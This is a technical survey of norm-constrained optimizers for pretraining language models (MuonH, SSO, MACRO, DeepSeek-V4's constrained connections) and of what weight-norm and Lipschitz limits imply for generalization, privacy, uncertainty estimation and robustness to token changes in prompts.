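Trained matrices need not resemble random ones. Loshchilov and colleagues found that nGPT's embeddings form clusters, and vectors that point in similar directions raise a matrix's norm. They also found that nGPT's attention matrices had much lower condition numbers than the standard model's. A low condition number limits the norm of a square matrix with unit rows, because the squared singular values average 1, so the smallest singular value is at most 1 and the largest is at most the condition number. However, the training method sets no upper bound on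 the condition number.

Every hidden state in nGPT has length 1, which rules out the possible token growth that accounted for most of the exponent in Newhouse and colleagues' Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. But nGPT normalizes the blocks' outputs without a constant in the denominator, and such a normalization has no Lipschitz bound.

The rescaling after each step is less of a problem. If all step sizes equal 0.2, the vector before rescaling is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 long, so rescaling magnifies a change by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Block outputs have no guaranteed minimum length. Even if each block had Lipschitz constant 1 and its output never became shorter than 0.1, one update could multiply distances by (0.8 + 0.2 × 10) × 1.67, or about 4.7. Over the 48 blocks of a 24-layer model, this gives a bound of about 10³².

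## Pretraining language models with weight matrices on norm spheres

nGPT fixes the length of every row or column in a weight matrix. A looser and cheaper option fixes one number per matrix, its Frobenius or spectral norm, and also fixes how large each update is relative to the matrix. The aim is to keep activations and learning rates from drifting over a long training run.

The drift arises because normalization follows many of a transformer's weight matrices. Such a matrix is scale-invariant, or nearly so, meaning that doubling it barely changes the output, if at all. If all its entries are written as one long vector, only the direction of that vector matters. The effective learning rate is the angle by which an update turns the vector. As with weight normalization, this angle shrinks as the weights grow, regardless of the learning rate schedule.

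### Weight decay and rotational equilibrium

Ordinary training controls this angle indirectly, through weight decay. Suppose each update has Frobenius norm U before multiplication by the learning rate η, and is perpendicular to the weight matrix W. With weight decay λ, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖W_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖W‖² + η²U².

The first term shrinks the matrix and the second makes it grow. They balance when the norm is about U√(η/2λ), and each step then turns the matrix by about √(2ηλ) radians. Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium. For η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2, the angle is 1.6°. Successive updates overlap when the optimizer averages gradients. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed formula, which treats gradients as pure noise and yields 0.37° for AdamW with its usual averaging constant of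 0.9.

The learning rate and weight decay affect the angle only through their product. Wen and colleagues tested this by doubling the learning rate to 0.004 and halving the decay to 0.1. The two training curves were almost identical, while the norms of the query and key matrices roughly doubled, as the formula predicts.

At these settings, the gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium value takes about 870 steps to halve, and that equilibrium value changes whenever the schedule changes η. Constraining the norm fixes the relation between learning rate and angle from the first step.

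### Scion and MuonH

The optimizer Scion, from Pethick and colleagues (2025), keeps each matrix inside a norm ball. For a hidden layer with a spectral ball of radius ρ, it finds the point of the ball that lies furthest downhill, −ρ·msign(M), where M is the averaged gradient. It then moves the weights a fraction γ of the way there:

W ← (1 − γ)W − γρ·msign(M).

With η = γρ and λ = 1/ρ, this update is Muon with weight decay, which keeps the norm within 1/λ without a separate projection. Scion uses other norms for the first and last layers. The constraint only caps the norm, so a matrix can still shrink, and an update of the same size then rotates it by a larger angle.

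MuonH keeps the Frobenius norm of each constrained weight matrix at its initial value, R. It belongs to Hyperball, a family of methods that Wen and colleagues designed as a wrapper for any optimizer. At each step, the wrapper rescales the optimizer's update to norm ηR, where η is the learning rate, subtracts it from the weights, and rescales the result to norm R. If the update is perpendicular to the weights, a learning rate of 0.01 turns the matrix by 0.57° per step. Rescaling takes very little computation, and no weight decay is needed. Embeddings and the learned factors in normalization layers stay unconstrained because their size carries information.

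On models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more tokens to match MuonH's loss, but only about 10% more to match that of Muon with weight decay. The abstract describes the 20–30% as a gain over "weight decay baselines", but that figure is relative to AdamW, and MuonH's gain over Muon was roughly 9–18%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with MuonH on 159 billion tokens finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Wen and colleagues chose the settings for both runs by hand, which makes that comparison less reliable.

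The gain over Muon disappeared on a public benchmark that counts the steps a small GPT-2-style model needs to reach a loss of about 3.28. Muon with weight decay and MuonH both needed 3,325 steps, although MuonH ended with a slightly lower loss. AdamW improved more, from 5,625 steps to 4,875.

Fixing the norm also made it easier to reuse a learning rate across depths. When Wen and colleagues varied the depth from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon, but only about 1.4 for the constrained versions. That is at most one step in their search, where neighbouring values differed by a factor of 1.4.

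### The sphere as a learning-rate schedule

MuonH typically trails Muon early in training and overtakes it late. This is odd if the norm of the weights doesn't affect the output, and two groups traced it to the effective learning rate. Muon's effective learning rate drops early as the weights grow, while MuonH's follows the learning rate schedule, so its steps stay larger for longer. Larger steps keep the loss noisy at first but can make more progress, which becomes visible in the loss once the learning rate falls.

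Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, recorded the effective learning rate of a MuonH run at every step and then adjusted Muon's learning rate to match it. Muon's loss curve then largely matched MuonH's, and adjusting MuonH to match Muon also worked. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, proved that the two methods follow the same path in an exactly scale-invariant network if their starting points, training batches, averaged gradients and angles match. In their experiments, the curves also nearly coincided in a network without exact scale invariance.

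This result makes optimizers harder to compare. In one experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the scheduled learning rate fell to 10% of its peak by the end of training. MuonH's effective rate also fell to 10%, but Muon's fell to 4.7% on average, as it would if the weight norms had roughly doubled after the peak. Matching these final ratios did not remove MuonH's lead, but giving Muon the whole schedule implied by the MuonH run transferred the advantage to Muon.

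The sphere therefore seems to help mainly by changing the size of the steps. That can still be useful in practice, since Xiao and colleagues had to run MuonH first to find the schedule that made Muon match it. But the schedule and the optimizer still have to be chosen when the norm is constant. When Xiao and colleagues made MuonH's learning rate fall faster, it improved sooner but sometimes finished worse than Muon. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), MuonH had a lower loss than a constrained version of Shampoo, an older matrix optimizer, at the smallest of four batch sizes and a higher loss at the other three.

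### Steepest descent on the spectral sphere

A Frobenius sphere controls the average size of the singular values but not the largest one. The Spectral Sphere Optimizer (SSO), from *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* by Tian Xie and colleagues, fixes the spectral norm of a weight matrix W at a radius R. Each update is −ηRΦ, where Φ has spectral norm 1 and is chosen to lower the training error fastest while keeping the spectral norm of W constant to first order.

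Let u and v be the top left and right singular vectors of W, and let Θ = uvᵀ. A small change to W alters its largest singular value by the sum of the entrywise products of Θ and the change, written ⟨Θ, change⟩. The tangent condition is therefore

⟨Θ, Φ⟩ = 0.

This is a single equation, whereas the tangent condition for manifold Muon is a whole matrix equation. The search thus needs only one unknown number μ, a Lagrange multiplier. With G as the averaged gradient, the best step has the form

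Φ = msign(G + μΘ),

and μ must make h(μ) = ⟨Θ, msign(G + μΘ)⟩ equal to zero. As μ increases, h never decreases, and it goes from −1 to 1. The program first finds an interval in which h changes sign, usually in fewer than two steps, and then halves the interval five to seven times. Every evaluation of h takes another matrix sign. The tangent condition holds only to first order, so the program also divides W by its spectral norm, estimated by power iteration, and multiplies by R.

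For example, let W be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5, let R = 1, and let G have rows (3, −2) and (2, 1). Then Θ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Choosing μ = −4 gives a matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (2, 1), whose matrix sign has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Its top left entry is zero, as required. With η = 0.1, this tangent step gives a matrix of norm 1.007 before rescaling. An ordinary Muon step would lower the norm to 0.933, and rescaling would undo much of that change. After rescaling, the first-order drop in training error is 0.42 for the tangent step and 0.35 for the Muon step.

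The second method, MuonSphere, is a Muon step followed by rescaling. It skips the search by setting μ to zero. Xie and colleagues describe it as similar to Scion and recommend it when computing time matters most.

### Speed, cost and stability at larger sizes

Xie and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. AdamW finished with a validation loss of 2.588 after about 23,000 steps. Muon reached that loss in 12% fewer steps and SSO in 19% fewer. In the table, the hours are the number of steps multiplied by the measured time per step, and the last column gives the average accuracy over eight language tests.

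| Optimizer | Seconds per step | Hours to reach 2.588 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 6.73 | 43.0 | 54.75% |
| Muon | 6.88 | 38.7 | 55.26% |
| MuonSphere | 6.95 | – | 56.19% |
| SSO | 7.67 | 39.7 | 56.35% |

An SSO step took 11.45% longer than a Muon step. By these figures, Muon reached AdamW's final loss about an hour sooner than SSO, despite needing more steps. SSO does better if tokens are the limiting factor. MuonSphere is attractive whether time or tokens are limited, since it had nearly the same test accuracy as SSO and took only 1% longer per step than Muon.

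All four optimizers used a learning rate of 0.005, the best value for AdamW. Muon and SSO both do best at about 0.01, so the experiment probably understates their lead over AdamW. It may also misstate the gap between Muon and SSO, since the low learning rate may hurt one more than the other.

The stability results are clearer. Activations in the AdamW model grew to about 100 times the size of those in the other models, while Muon's drifted slightly and SSO's stayed nearly constant. In a 200-layer network, AdamW's training loss spiked frequently, while SSO had the lowest loss and the fewest disturbances. Xie and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active per token. Such a model wastes capacity if it sends most tokens to a few experts. SSO distributed tokens most evenly and reached the lowest loss, while AdamW's distribution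 was uneven and prone to sudden shifts.

The radius and the choice of matrices need tuning. An RMS-to-RMS norm of about 2 gave the lowest loss in Xie and colleagues' tests. Programs often store the query, key and value weights of all attention heads as one large matrix, but constraining each head's part separately clearly improved results.

### Overlap with normalization and weight decay

An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, examined how much a sphere adds to the stabilizers that transformers already have. Their optimizer, MACRO, avoids SSO's search. It projects the averaged gradient onto the tangent space, takes one matrix sign, scales the step to the radius, and returns the weights to the sphere. The matrix sign can tilt the step out of the tangent space. In the example above, the top left entry of Φ would be 0.24 instead of 0. The first-order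 drop in training error after rescaling is 0.43, so skipping the search does not reduce the drop in that example.

The first models trained had 330 million parameters and lacked the usual RMSNorm layers, which divide a vector by its RMS norm and multiply each entry by a learned factor called its gain. The table gives the models' validation losses at five learning rates.

| Optimizer | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
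|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.912 | 2.849 | 2.823 | 2.813 | diverged |
| MACRO, Frobenius sphere | 2.901 | 2.825 | 2.787 | 2.758 | 2.781 |
| MACRO, spectral sphere | 2.820 | 2.768 | 2.747 | 2.739 | 2.819 |

Muon diverged at the highest learning rate, while both constrained versions trained stably. At each method's best setting, the spectral sphere lowered perplexity by about 7% compared with Muon. However, the networks still normalized the embeddings, the queries and keys, the attention output and part of each MLP, without learned gains. The test therefore shows only that a norm constraint can replace some of the normalization in a transformer.

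With the standard RMSNorm layers restored, the radius hardly mattered. At 600 million parameters, perplexity stayed between 15.28 and 15.31 when the spectral radius was raised fivefold. The learned gains shrank as the radius grew, which offset much of the change. Weight decay also became redundant, since adding it to MACRO changed the loss by at most 0.001.

On the Frobenius sphere, the whole matrix turned by about η radians per step throughout training, as the geometry predicts. On the spectral sphere, An and colleagues measured the rotation of the top singular vectors, which is at most about ηR/(R − σ₂) per step, where σ₂ is the second-largest singular value. With R = 1 and η = 0.01, this limit is 1.1° if σ₂ is 0.5 and 5.7° if σ₂ is 0.9. The measured angles fluctuated from step to step but did not drift.

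### Updates lost to rounding

Fixing the relative size of updates helps keep them from being lost to rounding when weights are stored at low precision. The 16-bit format BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so the next number after 1 is 1 + 1/128, and adding 0.003 to 1 rounds back to 1. In general, an update is lost if it is smaller than a threshold between 1/510 and 1/256 of the weight, depending on the weight's digits.

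An and colleagues switched the stored weights, gradients and optimizer state from 32-bit numbers to BF16. The table shows how much the validation loss rose.

| Optimizer | 240 million parameters | 600 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.147 | 0.939 |
| MACRO, Frobenius sphere | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| MACRO, spectral sphere | 0.032 | 0.048 |

Muon failed partly because rounding erased its weight decay. A decay of 0.1% per step is too small to change any weight after rounding. One key matrix grew to a Frobenius norm of about 129, while its updates had a norm of about 0.32. The ratio of update norm to weight norm, 0.0025, is in the range where rounding erases many updates.

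The constrained versions keep the ratio of update size to weight size close to the learning rate, so they lose updates to rounding mainly at the end of the schedule. In a simple model with normally distributed weights and updates, about 98% of the total update size survives at a learning rate of 0.01, 71% at 0.002 and 25% at 0.0005. Practitioners usually avoid this loss by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, or by rounding up or down at random so that small updates survive on average. The sphere's advantage here therefore matters most to someone who wants to save the memory used by the 32-bit copy.

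### Results up to 1.2 billion parameters

An and colleagues then compared the methods on standard architectures, with 40 training tokens per parameter and five random seeds. They also built a version of MuonH for the spectral sphere. The table gives validation perplexities.

| Optimizer | 240 million | 600 million | 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 20.72 | 15.37 | 12.99 |
| MuonH, Frobenius sphere | 20.55 | 15.23 | 12.92 |
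| MuonH, spectral sphere | 20.63 | 15.33 | 12.88 |
| SSO | 20.59 | 15.32 | – |
| MACRO, Frobenius sphere | 20.58 | 15.29 | 12.85 |
| MACRO, spectral sphere | 20.50 | 15.30 | 12.90 |

Every constrained method in the table beat Muon, but the best improvement at each model size was only about 1%. No method was best at all three sizes. An and colleagues write that the Frobenius version of MACRO did better than the spectral one at every size, but in their results the spectral version did better at 240 million parameters. Given the findings about effective learning rates, a better schedule for Muon might close some of the gap.

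The Frobenius version of MACRO lengthened training by 1.6% compared with Muon. SSO was much slower in this test than in its developers' own because it ran without their specialized code. It used 14% of the processor's theoretical capacity, compared with 35% for the spectral version of MACRO. An and colleagues left SSO out of their 1.2-billion-parameter runs because it was so slow. A carefully optimized implementation can achieve the 11.45% overhead, but the overhead is likely to be higher without that optimization.

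### Why fixed norms do not bound the network

None of these constraints limits how steep the trained network can be. In an exactly scale-invariant network, matrices trained with ordinary weight decay can each be rescaled to any chosen norm without changing the function, so fixing the norm rules out no function, however steep. Wen and colleagues use a related argument in favour of MuonH. If a learned gain multiplies the input of a matrix, multiplying the matrix by c and dividing the gain by c leaves the function unchanged, so the constraint need not reduce what the network can represent. For the same reason, the constraint provides no Lipschitz bound.

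Constraining a matrix to a Frobenius sphere also limits its spectral norm only loosely. An and colleagues observed that the spectral norm stayed in moderate proportion to the Frobenius norm during their runs, but their optimizer does not enforce this. SSO controls the spectral norm, apart from errors in power iteration. However, the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained with it contain normalization layers with unconstrained gains, and their MLP blocks multiply two functions of the input. As with the models of Newhouse and colleagues, their outputs could still change sharply in response to small changes in input, even if activations remain steady.

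### Constrained mixing in DeepSeek-V4

Even with all hidden matrices on spheres, Xie and colleagues found that most extreme activations came from the residual stream, the running sum that carries each token through the network. Hyper-connections widen this stream to n parallel copies, and each layer mixes them:

X_new = BX + C·F(AX).

Here X holds the n copies as rows, A combines them into one input for the layer F, C distributes the output across the copies, and the small n × n matrix B mixes the copies. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) explains that a signal can explode or vanish in this design, as in a recurrent network, because it passes through the mixing matrices of all layers in turn.

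DeepSeek constrains B to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix has spectral norm 1, and so does any product of such matrices. For instance, the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) preserves the average of the two copies and reduces their difference to 40% of its original value. DeepSeek exponentiates the raw entries, then alternately rescales the columns and rows for 20 rounds. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out that a finite number of rounds does not guarantee an exactly doubly stochastic matrix, so the norm can slightly exceed 1.

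According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), two released models use these constrained connections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. These training runs are far larger than any described above, but the norm constraint applies only to the small mixing matrices. DeepSeek also trained the models with Muon and introduced a new form of attention, so we can't tell from their performance how much the constraint contributed.

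The mixing step can have a slope far above 1, because the network computes B from each input. For example, two copies might have values 1 and −1, and a change of 0.01 in the input might switch B from keeping them in place to swapping them. The first copy would then change by 2, which is 200 times the change in the input, even though both matrices are doubly stochastic.

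## Generalization, privacy and uncertainty estimates from norm limits

A network can have a low error on its training examples but a higher error on new ones, and the difference is called the generalization gap. A steep function can change sharply between neighbouring examples to fit accidental patterns, so limiting the weight norms, which limits steepness, might narrow the gap. A norm limit also limits how much one training example can change the weights, which matters for privacy. In residual networks, it keeps different inputs apart, which may help the network detect unfamiliar ones.

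### The margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a limit on test error that depends on the product of the spectral norms. With high probability over the draw of n training examples, every network satisfies, for every γ > 0,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + about ‖X‖R/(γn).

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so misclassified examples have negative margins. The word "about" is there because the formula omits constants, logarithms and a small term that depends only on n and the required confidence. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the training inputs' squared lengths. If every input has length B, the last term becomes BR/(γ√n), so quadrupling the data halves it.

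The spectral complexity R has two factors:

R = (∏ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖) · (Σ (‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖ᵣ / ‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The product on the left is the product bound, where ‖Aᵢ‖ is the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix and ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of its activation. The sum on the right measures how far the weights are from reference matrices Mᵢ chosen before training, such as zero for a plain network or the identity for a residual one. The norm ‖·‖ᵣ adds up the lengths of a matrix's rows. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with spectral norm 1 and reference zero, this norm is 1,000 if the matrix is orthogonal and at most 32 if it has rank 1.

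Dividing by γ makes the bound independent of scale, because if the references are zero, doubling the last matrix doubles both R and every margin. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound without this normalization would be invalid, since scaling up the weights enlarges the margins without changing any prediction.

The bound is far too loose to guarantee a particular test error. For a network with ten orthogonal 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrices and reference matrices of zero, the product bound is 1, but the other factor is about 31,600. No margin can exceed √2·B, because the norm of the score vector is at most that of the input. With 50,000 examples, the last term is therefore at least 100, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 1 would require about 500 million examples, even without the hidden factors.

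A loose bound can still be informative if it ranks networks correctly. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones, and found that the product of spectral norms closely followed the generalization gap. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed that growth. They also proved that the complexity of the class of networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r grows at least in proportion to r. They proved no such lower limit for the factor involving reference matrices, so a better analysis might shrink that factor.

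### Do norms predict which network generalizes?

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested such rankings on a much larger scale. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three values each. Repetitions and a second data set brought the total above 10,000. They trained every network to the same low training loss, so differences in fit could not explain differences in the generalization gap.

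Each measure's score is Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A perfect measure scores 1, and guessing scores 0. Dropout, in the last column, switches off random neurons during training. The path norm combines the products of weights along every route from input to output. Sharpness is high if changing the weights by a small fraction of their size raises the training error.

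| Measure | All pairs | Only depth differs | Only dropout differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.263 | 0.526 | −0.833 |
| Frobenius norm of weights | 0.073 | 0.330 | −0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.148 |

The spectral bound ranked about 77% of pairs incorrectly. Depth accounts for much of this failure. Deeper networks generalized better in these experiments, but each additional layer with a norm above 1 raises the product of the norms. More dropout usually narrowed the generalization gap while the norms grew.

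Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages hide failures. They compared 24 measures on pairs of settings that differed in one respect, and discarded pairs whose difference in test error was within the noise. Every measure always ranked at least one pair of settings wrongly. The spectral measures again did poorly on average, although norm-based measures best predicted the effect of changing the learning rate.

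Even the path norm, one of the better measures in the table, is unreliable. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing. With few training examples, lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to at least 100,000 but barely affected test error. The path norm is unreliable partly because normalization layers let weights grow without changing the function. They also cite a proof from *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) that no bound can be uniformly tight when a network has far more parameters than it needs.

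These comparisons do not show whether a norm limit helps. None of the networks had enforced limits, so their norms were by-products of depth, dropout and learning rate. A limit might still improve a given network, even if norms poorly predict which of two networks is better.

### Penalizing the spectral norm

A more direct test is to lower the norms and see whether accuracy improves. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added (λ/2)·Σσ² to the training error, where σ is the spectral norm of each weight matrix. Like spectral weight decay, this penalty shrinks only the largest singular value of each matrix. They estimated σ with one round of power iteration per step, reshaping convolution kernels into matrices.

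The table gives test accuracy in percent. VGGNet, NIN and DenseNet are convolutional classifiers, and the batch is the number of examples per training step.

| Network and data | Batch | No penalty | Weight decay | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
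| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

The spectral penalty beat training without a penalty in every row. It also beat weight decay by 0.8 to 2.6 points at the large batch size, but at the small batch size each penalty did better in two rows. Yoshida and Miyato write that their method had the smallest generalization gap except on STL-10, but weight decay had a smaller gap for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with small batches (8.0 points against 9.5). They give no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

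They argue that the gain comes from lower sensitivity to the input, because the slope of the loss at test images rose and fell with the gap. That correlation would partly arise anyway, because the slope of cross-entropy is large wherever a network is confidently wrong, so more test errors tend to produce steeper slopes. A change in effective learning rate could also explain some of the benefit, since DenseNet normally contains normalization layers. Sedghi and colleagues also lowered CIFAR-10 error by capping norms, but capping the wrong norm worked equally well. Norm penalties can evidently improve accuracy, but these experiments do not show that a smaller Lipschitz constant is the reason.

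### The law of robustness

A small Lipschitz constant also limits what a network can memorize. Suppose that the labels contain random noise. A function whose training error is below the noise level must have fitted some of that noise. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that for n examples of d numbers each, every such function in a family with p parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

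√(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (n) with 3,072 numbers each (d), so nd is about 154 million. With 10 million parameters, the formula gives √15.4, or about 3.9. Lowering this to 1 would take about 154 million parameters, so a fit that smooth needs d times the roughly 50,000 parameters required just to fit the labels.

The proof works by comparing the number of functions in a family with the chance that any one of them fits random labels. In many dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at almost all random inputs, a property called isoperimetry. A fixed function therefore rarely matches both the labels 1 and −1, and the chance that it matches all n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains about eᵖ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L²,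 which rearranges to the formula. The result is nearly the best possible, because placing a smooth bump at each training point fits every label with n(d + 1) parameters and a moderate slope.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The function varies smoothly with its parameters, whose size grows at most polynomially with n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Points spread evenly over a sphere are an example.
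- The labels contain noise, and the function fits them to below the noise level.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to inputs that do not satisfy isoperimetry.

The figure of 3.9 shows how the limit scales but is not a proven bound. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) quotes the original theorem with a factor of 1/512 and a logarithm that lowers the limit further. With an isoperimetry constant of 1, the proven limit for this example is below 0.008. For the theorem to hold with 95% probability for 50,000 examples, the squared error must also be at least 0.82 below the noise level. Labels between −1 and 1 have a variance of at most 1, so they would have to be almost pure noise.

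Real images also vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke mention an estimate of about 40 effective dimensions for ImageNet. Using 40 instead of 3,072 in the CIFAR-10 example lowers the result from 3.9 to 0.45. Bubeck and Sellke speculate that a good robust ImageNet classifier might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but stress how uncertain this is. The largest LipNeXt model has 2 billion. Size alone does not guarantee robustness, since the law gives only a minimum.

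The law also implies that a small network with a low enough Lipschitz bound cannot reproduce noisy labels, which supports using norm limits to protect against overfitting. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues fitted a 1-Lipschitz network to random labels with 99.96% accuracy, but this is consistent with the law because a classification counts as correct however small its margin, while the law requires the output to be close to the label's numerical value.

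### Private training without clipping

A network can reveal details of the examples it has memorized. Differential privacy limits this risk by requiring that adding or removing one example change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small probability δ. The standard method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each example, clips any longer than C to that length, averages them and adds random noise proportional to C. Storing separate gradients takes memory, and clipping can change the direction of the average.

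*DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) used Lipschitz networks to avoid clipping gradients. The method relies on a gradient limit that Lin and colleagues derived for GANs. The limit applies to networks without biases whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations have slope at most 1 and send zero to zero. One example's gradient for a weight matrix is then at most the length of the network's input times the length of the loss's gradient at the network's output. For cross-entropy, the second length is at most √2, so an input of length 1 gives a gradient of at most √2 per layer, or √20 ≈ 4.5 for ten layers together.

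This limit is known before training starts, so it can replace C. In a batch of 1,000, one example changes the average gradient by at most 0.0045. If the noise added to each weight has this standard deviation, the noise vector for a network with a million weights has a length of about 4.5, the same as the largest possible gradient. Noise this large makes private training difficult, with or without clipping. Larger batches help because they reduce the noise in the average.

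The accuracy of the method depends on how close real gradients come to the limit. If they are typically a tenth as long, the noise is ten times larger than a tight limit would require. Clipping lets the engineer choose a smaller C but distorts gradients longer than C. Orthogonal layers help bring gradients closer to the limit because they preserve the length of the signal. Raising the temperature of the loss improves the accuracy of 1-Lipschitz classifiers but also raises the gradient limit, and therefore the noise.

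The norm limit must be a hard constraint because the privacy guarantee depends on it. If every norm is 1% too large, the gradient of one matrix in a ten-layer network can exceed its limit by 9%, because the signals pass through nine other matrices. Returning the weights to the constraint set after a noisy update does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because this step does not use the training data.

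### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary classifiers can assign high confidence to images unlike any in their training data. One reason is that a network may map an unfamiliar image to almost the same internal features as a familiar one, so the output layer gives both nearly the same prediction. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that uncertainty should depend on an input's distance from the training data as well as from the decision boundary.

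SNGP, introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), applies spectral normalization to a network's hidden layers after each training step and replaces its output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training points.

Spectral normalization alone only limits how much distances can grow. Residual connections also keep distances from collapsing because, as in invertible networks, a block whose residual branch has Lipschitz constant L < 1 preserves at least a fraction 1 − L of every distance. Two different images therefore cannot end up with identical features.

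The output layer keeps a precision matrix, which records how much evidence the training data provide in each direction of feature space. In a simple linear version, suppose the precision starts at 1 and a thousand training examples have features of length 1 in the same direction. The precision in that direction rises to 1,001, so the variance of a prediction there falls to about 0.001. In a perpendicular direction, the variance stays at 1. SNGP makes its predictions less confident as the variance increases. A prediction takes one pass through the network and little extra computation, whereas an ensemble runs several networks.

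The guarantee behind this method weakens quickly with depth. Ten blocks may shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size with L = 0.5, and to 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size with L = 0.9. Layers without a residual connection, such as many that reduce an image's resolution, guarantee no lower limit on the distance. L may also exceed its target if training uses the reshaped kernel to measure convolutions.

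Preserving distances between images may also be the wrong goal. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change it more in Euclidean distance than adding a small unfamiliar object. A good classifier should be insensitive to the shift, so it has to shrink some distances while preserving others. A norm limit can't do this selectively because it applies equally to all directions. An improvement from SNGP would not prove that preserved distances caused it, because spectral normalization also changes training and the new output layer changes the confidence estimates.

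## What a bound can guarantee about a language model's behavior

Euclidean distance is an imperfect measure of how much two images differ in content, and a worse one for text. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a user can replace, insert or delete a token but cannot change one by 1%. Even the smallest edit therefore changes the input vectors by a large amount. A Lipschitz bound's implications for a model's behavior depend on the size of that change and on how the model turns scores into text.

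A reader might draw any of four conclusions from a small Lipschitz bound about what happens when the prompt changes slightly. The table lists what each conclusion requires besides a bound on a single forward pass, which scores every possible next token.

| Conclusion | Further requirement |
|---|---|
| The scores move little | the prompt's vectors move little |
| The next token stays the same | a margin larger than the possible change in the gap between scores |
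| The whole answer stays the same | such a margin at every token, and no random sampling |
| The answer stays acceptable | a separate test of what counts as acceptable |

### Replacing one token

Newhouse and colleagues' language model with a bound of 10 represents each token by a vector of RMS norm 1. If the vectors of two tokens are perpendicular, the RMS distance between them is √2, or about 1.4. Replacing one token with the other therefore changes the output by at most 14.

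The meaning of 14 depends on the output norm. Newhouse and colleagues don't describe the output layer separately, but they generally use the RMS-to-RMS norm for weight matrices, which implies an RMS change over the vocabulary. With 50,000 possible tokens, an RMS change of 14.1 has a Euclidean length of about 3,160, and all of it could be in a single token's score. If one score rises and another falls, the gap between them can change by √2 times as much, or about 4,470. A margin of 5 makes the top token about 150 times as probable as the runner-up, so no realistic margin would be large enough to guarantee the next token.

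When one token in a prompt is replaced, the Lipschitz bound adds almost nothing to the limit already set by the size of the activations. According to Newhouse and colleagues, no activation in this model has an RMS norm above 1, and the model multiplies its final scores by 8. The score vectors for any two prompts can therefore differ by at most about 16, compared with 14 from the Lipschitz bound.

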